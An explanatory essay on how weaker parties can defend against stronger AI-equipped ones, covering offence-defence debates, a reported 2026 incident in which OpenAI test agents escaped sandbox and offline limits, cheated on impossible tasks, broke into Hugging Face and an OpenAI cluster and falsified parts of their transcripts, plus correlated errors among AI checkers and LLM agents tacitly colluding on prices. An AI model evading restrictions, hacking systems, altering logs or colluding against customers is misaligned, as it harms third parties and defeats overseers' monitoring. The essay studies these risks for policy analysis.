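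In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that AIs would be designing the defences too. If the best AIs were all on the same side, they could fail to produce any defence that stood in their way, or produce a poor version. Even when a defence is possible, people may not build it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots.

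Tom Davidson defended Buterin, arguing that an AI trying to take over would need years to build factories and other infrastructure, so defenders who were six months behind could still have time. He also argued that people could test whether an AI was holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and comparing its list with one by human experts. Kokotajlo doubted that this test would settle whether the AI was holding back, because it could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and people would disagree about whether that was suspicious.

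Buterin's case looks strongest for software with few enough flaws that defenders can repair nearly all of them, because an attacker's extra ability then helps little. It looks weakest for persuasion and for attacks nobody has thought of, because defenders can't tell when they have covered everything. His case also assumes that defenders have a capable and loyal AI, and Kokotajlo's doubt about where they would get one is hard to answer. That doubt matters less when the attacker is a criminal or a company whose AI is a few months ahead, because defenders would then have access to other AIs of similar ability.

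### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into practice software. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were meant to work alone and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

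For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on OpenAI's premises for METR. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be seeking information about the test's automatic scorer more than the answers themselves. They believed it would reject correct answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack couldn't improve their scores.

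On 10 July, an agent found passwords and similar credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Over the next two days, agents used these and previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers and spread through them. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, the agents spent about two and a half days inside, and the company recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions.

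AI tools helped Hugging Face notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which language models sort through security records and separate real warnings from everyday noise. Several related warnings together revealed the attack. Staff then closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled credentials and tightened access. The agents had spread over a weekend, and staff also changed the alert system so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

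Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the records, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody has compared this with what the same staff could have done without AI, so the company's own estimate is the only measure of the benefit.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring first raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

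The victim therefore caught the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI was running the agents and could read their reasoning. One OpenAI team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

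OpenAI's own defences did no better than the victim's, although it had the stronger models. By 8 July, it had rebuilt the internal service that the agents were misusing, cancelled their credentials and tightened its controls. These repairs didn't help much because other weaknesses remained. The agents got back onto the internet the same day by another route, and by 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

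The damage at Hugging Face was limited. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). But the company's defence may not be the only reason. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues don't know, so the attack may already have been fading when Hugging Face responded. Fortune (2026) also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker trying to cause damage could have done far more in two and a half days.

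Most victims also couldn't afford such an investigation. Wijk and colleagues had to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A weaker party that relies on logs to learn what a stronger system did would need copies that the system can't alter.

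### The months before attackers catch up

Attackers outside the leading AI companies will often have to use open-weight models, so defenders need to know how far those models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

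AISI measured in two ways how far open models lag behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

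The simulated networks had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show how far models get when nobody resists. The lag could also grow again, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 that open models may take longer to match.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A defender with the newest closed model has a few months to find and repair flaws before a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw has the same ability. Attacks will also get cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

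### Who gets the strongest tools

Anyone who can find a flaw to repair it can also find it to attack. Companies that sell powerful models therefore restrict what people can ask of them, but these restrictions can also block defenders. When Hugging Face began to analyse the break-in to its systems, it sent the attackers' commands to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

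Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, though it says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Even if an open model refuses, its users can remove the safeguards. Restrictions on closed models therefore keep attackers a few months behind, but they do the same to honest defenders without special access.

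One option is to restrict who can use a model instead of what they can ask it to do, as Anthropic does with Mythos and OpenAI does with its specialised cyber model. The Trump administration did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That month it was also debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), while US intelligence partners warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In each case, a company or a government decides who counts as a defender.

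It makes sense to start with the makers of widely used software, because when one of them repairs a flaw, everybody who installs the update benefits, including clinics and schools that would never get through the vetting. But the maker can't fix a clinic's weak passwords or search its records after a break-in. A clinic under attack also needs help that day and can't wait for somebody to review its application.

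Companies could approve small organisations in advance, or open an emergency route for victims. Each new customer would give attackers another place to steal or misuse access, so the companies have some reason to be strict. A security firm with access could instead use the tools on behalf of hundreds of clinics. That would need far fewer approvals, but the clinics would have to trust the firm with their patients' records, and an attacker who got into the firm might reach them all.

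## Pooling the agents of many weaker parties

A security firm that works for hundreds of clinics can afford tools and staff that no single clinic could. Patients might likewise pool their AI agents against an insurer that would beat any single patient. How much pooling helps depends on how reliably the side with more resources wins.

### How decisive size is

Economists use one formula to describe contests as different as lawsuits, strikes and wars. If one side puts in effort a and the other puts in effort b, the first side wins with probability

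p = a^m/(a^m + b^m)

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) attributes the formula to the economist Gordon Tullock. The exponent m measures how decisive greater effort is. When m is close to zero, the result is nearly a coin toss, whatever the two sides spend. When m is very large, the side that spends slightly more almost always wins.

Suppose the opponent has 100 times the resources of one user, and both sides use everything they have. The group's chance of winning is then:

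| Users acting as one | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

A hundred users together have an even chance whatever m is, but smaller groups do much better when m is low. At m = 2, ten users have only a 1% chance, so an organiser would have to recruit dozens of people before joining seemed worthwhile.

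These figures assume that the opponent can bring all its resources to every dispute. If an insurer split 100 lawyers across 100 disputes, each patient would face one lawyer. But an insurer that has trained an AI system on its claims records can use that system against every patient at once. Patients would therefore gain most from pooling things they can reuse, such as evidence and legal arguments.

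The weaker side may also fight harder. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) models contenders who divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them. In this model, poorer contenders have good reason to spend relatively more on fighting, and they often gain on richer ones. The richer side pulls further ahead only if conflict is decisive enough. If the opponent in the table spent only a tenth of its resources on the dispute while the users spent all of theirs, ten users would have an even chance of winning.

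But an insurer may fight a small claim hard because losing would set a precedent for thousands of others. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper shows how unequal stakes can make the weaker side give up. It uses a second formula, in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, so a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. He thinks this formula suits contests where information is imperfect or the stronger side gets tired or distracted. In one example, winning is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing, which leaves it a 7% chance of winning.

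A patient with one scan at stake could be in the second position. If one ruling would benefit four such patients, it would be worth as much to them together as to the insurer. In Hirshleifer's model, the insurer could then no longer count on them to give up. Pooling therefore increases what a group has to gain as well as what it can spend.

### Can people copy a powerful AI?

A powerful AI might also use methods that people would never think of. According to the strategy-stealing argument, people with AI of their own could copy those methods. The argument's mathematical basis includes two theorems by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

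In these games, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed prize, under rules that treat all players alike. Suppose each player represents an equal amount of resources, and an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) controls 1% of the players. People can divide the other 99% into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's, and have each group choose its actions the same way the AI does. Each of the 100 groups then gets 1% of the prize on average, which leaves people with 99%.

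The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with each other, as long as each is as well coordinated internally as the AI is. But people have to know how the AI chooses its actions, which may be hard to find out. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on where someone is and what they already have. People would have to copy how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and she says it isn't obvious how they could work that out.

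*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to the long-term future. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, an equally large group of people could do something similar and gain about as much influence, to use for whatever they turned out to want. If this is true, people don't need to prevent every unaligned AI from existing, as long as they and their own AIs start with most of the resources.

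The argument doesn't help a single small user, because it depends on a majority being able to divide itself into copies of a minority. A patient with 1% of the insurer's resources could imitate what the insurer does with any 1% of its own, but couldn't build a database of millions of claims. The theorem might therefore protect people in general against a small unaligned AI while giving each of them no protection against a large company.

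Taylor's other theorem shows how badly a minority can do. Suppose everyone names a number from 1 to 100, and the players who named the most popular number share the prize. A group with more than half the players can secretly choose a number at random and all name it. The other players can then expect at most 1% of the prize between them, even if they make up 49% of the players.

A narrow majority isn't safe either. Commenters on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a group with almost two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. For example, five players start with 20 points each and choose red or blue. Each player in the larger group then gives 10 points to each player in the smaller group. Two players who agree to choose different colours always finish with a combined total of at least 50 of the 100 points, so the other three can't get more than half. Similarly,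 patients could pool slightly more resources than their insurer has and still get less than their share.

### Where copying fails

Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail, and several affect whether people could successfully pool their strength. People can copy an unaligned AI's methods only if they have capable AIs that are loyal to them. If nobody knows how to build such AIs, or if making an AI loyal makes it less capable, people's larger share of the resources may not be enough.

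Persuasion could also favor an unaligned AI, which might talk people out of their resources or their goals, while no argument of theirs would change its own goals. In the discussion under his post, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

An unaligned AI may also be able to make threats that people can't make in return. It could threaten people with a pandemic without being at risk itself, because it doesn't need food or clean air as they do. Better defences could make such threats less frightening, as Buterin argues. Ordinary disputes can be lopsided in the same way. An insurer can threaten to delay a case until after the patient needs the scan, and even a thousand patients acting together can't threaten the insurer's health in return.

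Reckless agents could also gain an advantage. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of destroying everything but would otherwise double the influence of whoever used it first. An AI that cared only about its expected influence would use it, because a 90% chance of doubling its influence is worth an expected 1.8 times what it has now. People who refused because they wanted to survive would have a 90% chance of falling behind.

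Coordination may also be easier for AIs. Copies of the same AI could share a goal and trust each other with information, while people in the same group might argue about what they want. Taylor's theorem holds even if the 99 groups act separately, but it assumes that the members of each group don't work against each other.

### Copying a plan that nobody understands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised a further objection in the discussion with Christiano. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and respects their wishes. But people make mistakes, and they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Dai argued that an AI respecting those limits would lose to one that simply pursued its goal.

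Christiano replied that the user could leave the choice of strategy to the AI. For example, the user could tell it to make money, rather than to start a car company, and to ensure that the user stayed in control of any company it started and the profits. The AI would learn from an even more capable AI system, which would know everything the unaligned AIs knew about which resources were useful.

Dai answered that this seemed to rely on two different ideas of what the user wants. Christiano had earlier described AIs that follow narrow wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, and these AIs seem safe. An AI told to gain influence is more competitive but has much more freedom. Christiano said he had meant what people would want after thinking it through, and that the narrow methods were steps in training a more capable AI. Other readers still found the distinction confusing.

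Christiano's reply shows that people can benefit from a strategy without understanding it. But they would have to trust an AI whose plans they couldn't check. This could be a particular problem for a pooled group. If the group's agent advised 10,000 patients to reject a settlement for reasons none of them could follow, some would probably accept the money anyway.

### Can good values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a harder version of the problem in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He assumed people had solved the technical problem of making AI loyal and asked whether AIs with good goals could still lose to AIs with other goals.

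Carlsmith first separated this from arms races. Two countries that build huge arsenals would both prefer to build smaller ones, so an agreement could help both. But an agreement is impossible if one side wants the race for its own sake. His example is a "locust", an agent that values nothing except growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else, good or bad, wouldn't do the same, and it has nothing to offer the locust in exchange for stopping.

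Carlsmith's locusts may never exist, but some of his other examples are more familiar. An agent willing to lie and cheat has options an honest one lacks, and an agent that has to protect fragile humans has an extra weakness. An insurer's system that made up exclusions could likewise have an advantage over patients' agents that wouldn't make up symptoms.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts. He finds this frightening, because whoever had the power to enforce such limits could become a tyrant or stop all progress. One commenter thought the danger was smaller than Carlsmith suggested. There was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, the commenter argued, so letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith had already said in the talk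 that he didn't know how conflict in space would work, and was surprised at how confident others were.

### Why people don't pool their strength

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market tends to create power on the other side, which he called countervailing power. For example, workers at large steel companies formed unions, and large retail chains bargained down the prices of large manufacturers.

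Another economist, Mancur Olson, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such a counterweight often fails to appear. Suppose a campaign against an insurer would win $50 for each of 10,000 patients, and a $10 contribution from one patient raises the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. That increase is worth half a cent to the patient. Each patient does better by leaving the others to pay, which is called free riding, so the campaign may never start even though $500,000 is at stake. If ten companies shared the same $500,000, each would have $50,000 to gain and a much better reason to contribute.

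AI agents might make groups far easier to organise. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little money or effort. It usually takes a lot of both, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks agents could do nearly all of this work.

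In Krier's main example, a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for accepting the pollution. Krier compares the coalition to a union and says it solves the collective action problem. He also proposes public support so that poorer residents can have an agent.

In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) starts from a similar premise and envisions agents that mobilise, negotiate and verify cheaply on people's behalf. Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so the thesis isn't fully independent support.

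### What cheap bargaining does not solve

Lowering the cost of taking part doesn't remove the incentive to free ride. If agents cut that cost from $10 to one cent, the patient in Olson's problem would still get back only half a cent. Many people would probably not care about losing half a cent, and might leave their agents set to join by default. But most would care if the campaign asked them to contribute a significant amount for an expert witness or to turn down a settlement.

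Agents could instead make conditional promises. If each of the 10,000 patients pledged $10 only on condition that all the others did too, nobody could leave the cost to the rest. But every patient would have a veto, and some might demand extra money for agreeing. A group can avoid both problems if it can limit the benefits to its members. This is possible with a refund but not with clean air, which residents breathe whether or not they paid.

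Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with vetoes. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every homeowner the same amount. Krier argues that homeowners do best by entering their true figure, because exaggerating wouldn't raise their payment and could make the deal fail.

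Whether a homeowner can gain by exaggerating depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose 99 homeowners would accept $10,000 and the last would need $30,000. If all must agree and receive the same amount, the price has to be $30,000 each. The last homeowner could then claim to need $35,000 and gain an extra $5,000 if the developer still accepted. Exaggerating would be harder if the developer named a price first and the homeowners only voted on it. With a majority vote, though, some of them might have to accept less than their loss.

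Krier proposes another safeguard against inflated demands, a tax on the value people claim. If somebody said a house was worth $10 million to stop a development, they would have to pay tax on that amount, which at a rate of 1% would be $100,000 a year. He also wants groups that block a project to compensate the people who would have benefited from it, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents.

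The speed of agent coalitions also has a drawback. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that effort can be a useful signal, and that job applications have become less informative now that AI can produce them by the hundred. If 10,000 patients each spend an evening writing to a regulator, the regulator learns that they care, but it has much less reason to think so if their agents form a coalition in a fraction of a second.

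### Who starts with the right

Even perfect bargaining can favour whoever was stronger at the start. Suppose the extra pollution is worth $3 million to the factory and does $500 of harm to each of the 10,000 residents, or $5 million in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least $5 million to pollute, so it doesn't. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least $3 million, or $300 each, not to. If they can afford only $200 each, the factory pollutes even though the harm exceeds the benefit.

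Poverty can change the result even when the residents hold the right to clean air. If they urgently need cash, they might sell it for $200 each, and the factory would pay $2 million in total to pollute. Krier acknowledges this with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. He treats who starts with which rights as a constitutional choice, to be settled by existing law and democratic politics. For some community decisions, he would have agents negotiate with equal votes instead of money.

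That leaves the most important decision to institutions that the strong may already influence. Krier concedes that these institutions are often slow and captured by special interests, but he hopes that agents can improve them. He also accepts that people can't bargain with somebody who plans to release a pathogen, and that the state has to prevent such attacks and enforce contracts. The strategy-stealing argument has a similar gap, because people can't protect themselves by copying an opponent's methods if the opponent kills them first.

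### Large parties can bargain cheaply too

Easier bargaining also helps the side that is already strong. Liang and Xu point out that agents let companies negotiate with suppliers that used to be too small to be worth negotiating with. Such a supplier might once have received the same standard terms as everybody else, but an agent could now find out which suppliers most need the business and offer them less. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, which hosts Krier's essay, a reader likewise warns that a world full of contracts could favour rich people with better agents.

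When bargaining takes little effort, a strong party can also use it to break up a coalition. An insurer facing 100 pooled patients could send each of them a private offer that expires in an hour. If half of them accepted, the others' chance of winning would fall from 50% to 33% at m = 1, and to 20% at m = 2. Each patient who left would make the insurer's next offer more attractive to those who stayed.

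Members could prevent this by agreeing in advance not to settle alone. The coalition's agents could also share every private offer, so nobody had to guess what the others were doing. But a ban on separate settlements could hurt a patient who urgently needed money for treatment. A fund that lent money to such members might hold the group together better than a strict rule.

The platforms that agents run on may also matter. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of agents in digital markets, supply-side results depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. If the insurer provided every patient's agent, it could leave out the ability to contact other patients. It would have a much harder time keeping patients apart if their agents could work across platforms.

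### Experiments with groups of agents

Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another, and it could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. A central planner helped only slightly. Agents that could issue IOUs didn't do much better and never began using the IOUs as money. When they added an exchange where agents could post bids and offers using money, every agent got what it wanted.

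The experiment suggests that groups of agents need well-designed institutions as well as easy communication. Ten thousand agents all dealing directly with each other would form almost 50 million pairs, while a central exchange would need only 10,000 connections. The exchange would also become a powerful intermediary, so its users would need some control over it. The experiment was about trade between equals, though, and the agents didn't have to agree on a common demand or stay united against an opponent.

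*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies which groups language-model agents choose to join. The paper assumes that each agent cares only about who else is in its group, and it values a group by how well the group would do a joint task. In one example, a group of two agents is worth 0.21, and adding a third lowers the value to 0.07. A larger group can be worth less because the calculation includes a cost that grows faster than the group's size. Such costs could also limit a coalition of patients, but patients facing an insurer gain leverage from their numbers, which performance on a joint task doesn't measure.

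### What unions have won

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several agreements that human unions have already reached on the use of AI. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, companies can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has agreements that cover human oversight of journalism made with AI.

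Groups can also obtain information that a single person would struggle to get. Spain's Riders Law requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. A patients' association with a similar right could learn how an insurer's system makes decisions and tell every member's agent.

A strong party may prefer to deal with a group. Harvard Law School's *Win Win Negotiations* describes developers who leased land from associations of ranchers. The developers may have paid more per acre than they would have paid ranchers individually, but they typically preferred landowners who understood the contracts. An insurer might similarly accept a common settlement because it is cheaper than thousands of separate disputes. Agents could weaken this motive by making separate disputes cheap too.

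A group has more leverage when the other side needs something from it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that researchers, journalists and artists bargain together over AI companies' right to train on their work. It recommends industry-wide joint ventures, and counts records of how people use AI products as information they could bargain over. One writer withholding a book hardly affects an AI company, but a whole industry withholding its new work could make the company's next model worse.

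Patients have less to withhold, because they can't choose whether they get sick and many can't easily change insurers. They could still pool their complaints and evidence, or switch together when their contracts allow it. Agents could make a group switch much easier by finding a suitable policy for each patient and moving everyone at the same time. But if all the agents ran on the same model, one mistake about what the new policies covered could leave every member worse off.

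## Collusion and shared errors among AI agents

Several agents make a better check than one only if they are fairly independent, so that one may catch what another misses, or object when another has a reason to keep quiet. Ten thousand agents that misread a new policy in the same way protect their users no better than one. Agents can lose their independence without anybody planning it. They may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. They may also collude, meaning that they cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve, sometimes only because each agent has found that it benefits from doing so.

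### Five checkers with one blind spot

Suppose five AI checkers each miss 30% of an insurer's improper refusals. If their errors are independent, about 0.24% of those refusals (0.3⁵) will be missed by all five.

Now suppose that 10% of the refusals fall in a blind spot that all five checkers share. Each checker still misses 30% overall, so it misses about 22% of the other refusals. Together, the five miss just over 10%, or about 1,005 in 10,000. Three checkers would miss 11%, and twenty would still miss 10%. Testing each checker separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would score the same as before.

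The blind spot could also matter more over time if the insurer's system learned which refusals got past the checkers and wrote more like them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, warns that tricks that fool one model can also fool others.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

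Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that used models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Not all of this increase is error, since 20 employers that ranked applicants perfectly would all interview the same people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to turn to. Similarly, if insurers' models make the same mistake about scans, a patient can't escape it by changing insurers.

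Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether mistakes become more similar as models improve. Good models agree often simply because they are both right, so raw agreement is misleading. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A standard correction is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

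If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear.

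The models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

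Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the models also shared a tendency to wrongly answer "contradiction". This accounted for half of the mistakes on the items that all nine models got wrong, although contradiction was the correct answer for only about a sixth of all items.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers questions more like those in an insurance dispute. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

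### Why copies add so little

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k checkers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets of questions that Kohli used.

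*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models that decided the outcomes of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was incomplete or misleading. Patients' assistants could fail together for the same reason if they all relied on the insurer's letter.

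Copies of a single model are the extreme case of shared error. Repeated runs average out the model's random errors but not its systematic ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A single run is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 runs is right only about 2% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that a large vote among copies is right exactly when the model's most common answer is right.

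*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how shared errors affect teams of agents making rough numerical estimates. Teams of 30 agents typically had an error only 1 to 2% smaller than a single agent's. The agents' random deviations were almost perfectly independent, but most of the error came from a bias that they all shared on each question. Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

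A rich party that runs a thousand copies of its agent therefore gains less than one might expect from using them as judges. The copies are much more useful for dividing up work, such as reading a thousand files.

### What diversity buys

Combining different models helps more, though less than it would if their errors were independent. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, having three AI-written versions of a program vote on the output cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or prompts.

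Models from different companies may still be similar, because the companies train on much of the same public text, build on common base models and aim for the same tests. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten panels of three from its five best small-model judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone. Judges that discussed their verdicts didn't beat the strongest judge either, because a judge that had been right could switch to a wrong verdict that another judge stated confidently.

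A patient who can afford only one option would therefore often do better to buy the best available model than a panel of weaker ones. A panel is more useful when somebody can investigate disagreements. In the Colombian test, a majority vote discarded many correct minority answers, but a lawyer who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed could have recovered many of them. This would take more work, and it still wouldn't catch errors that all the models shared.

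A patients' charity that tested assistants on past refusals could choose a better panel by comparing which cases each one missed. A slightly weaker model that catches what the others miss may be more useful than another strong model that misses the same cases they do. The charity could also include different kinds of checkers, such as a nurse or a simple program that compares dates and treatment codes. These may be less accurate overall than a frontier model, but they are less likely to fail on the same cases.

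### When collusion pays

Economists usually use the word collusion for sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense. The sellers' agents may do this while being perfectly loyal to the sellers. The same reasoning applies to an auditor that keeps quiet about fraud because the company it audits rewards its silence.

Let C be each seller's profit in one period when they all collude, N the profit when they all compete, and D the profit of a seller that undercuts the others while they still charge the high price. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Suppose that once anybody undercuts, everybody competes from then on. Colluding for ever is worth C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is therefore at least as good if

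δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market with four sellers. Each earns 0.20 per period if they all charge the monopoly price, and 0.08 if they compete. A seller that undercuts the other three by charging 1.50 earns 0.34 that period. If all four compete from then on, the undercut doesn't pay when δ, the value a seller places on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A company that values next year's profits 10% less than this year's and changes its prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997, well above that threshold. Meeting this condition means only that collusion can last. The sellers still have to settle on a high price without an agreement, and notice when somebody undercuts it.

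Rewards for informers make collusion harder to sustain. If D rose from 0.34 to 1.00, δ would have to be at least 0.87 for collusion to last. An auditor that will never deal with the company again has no future favours to lose, so its δ is effectively zero and it gains by reporting the fraud.

### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would reach high prices without being told to collude. Two GPT-4 agents, each setting the price for one firm, competed for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't communicate with each other. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92.

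Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts that Fish and colleagues used, though a shopkeeper might easily write either one with no thought of collusion. One prompt included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, and it led to an average price of about 1.69. The other included an instruction to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and it brought profits close to a monopolist's.

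In their notes, the agents seemed to be trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. This increased the agent's price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, as sellers do when they punish undercutting. In a repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, so the tendency had persisted through two years of AI progress.

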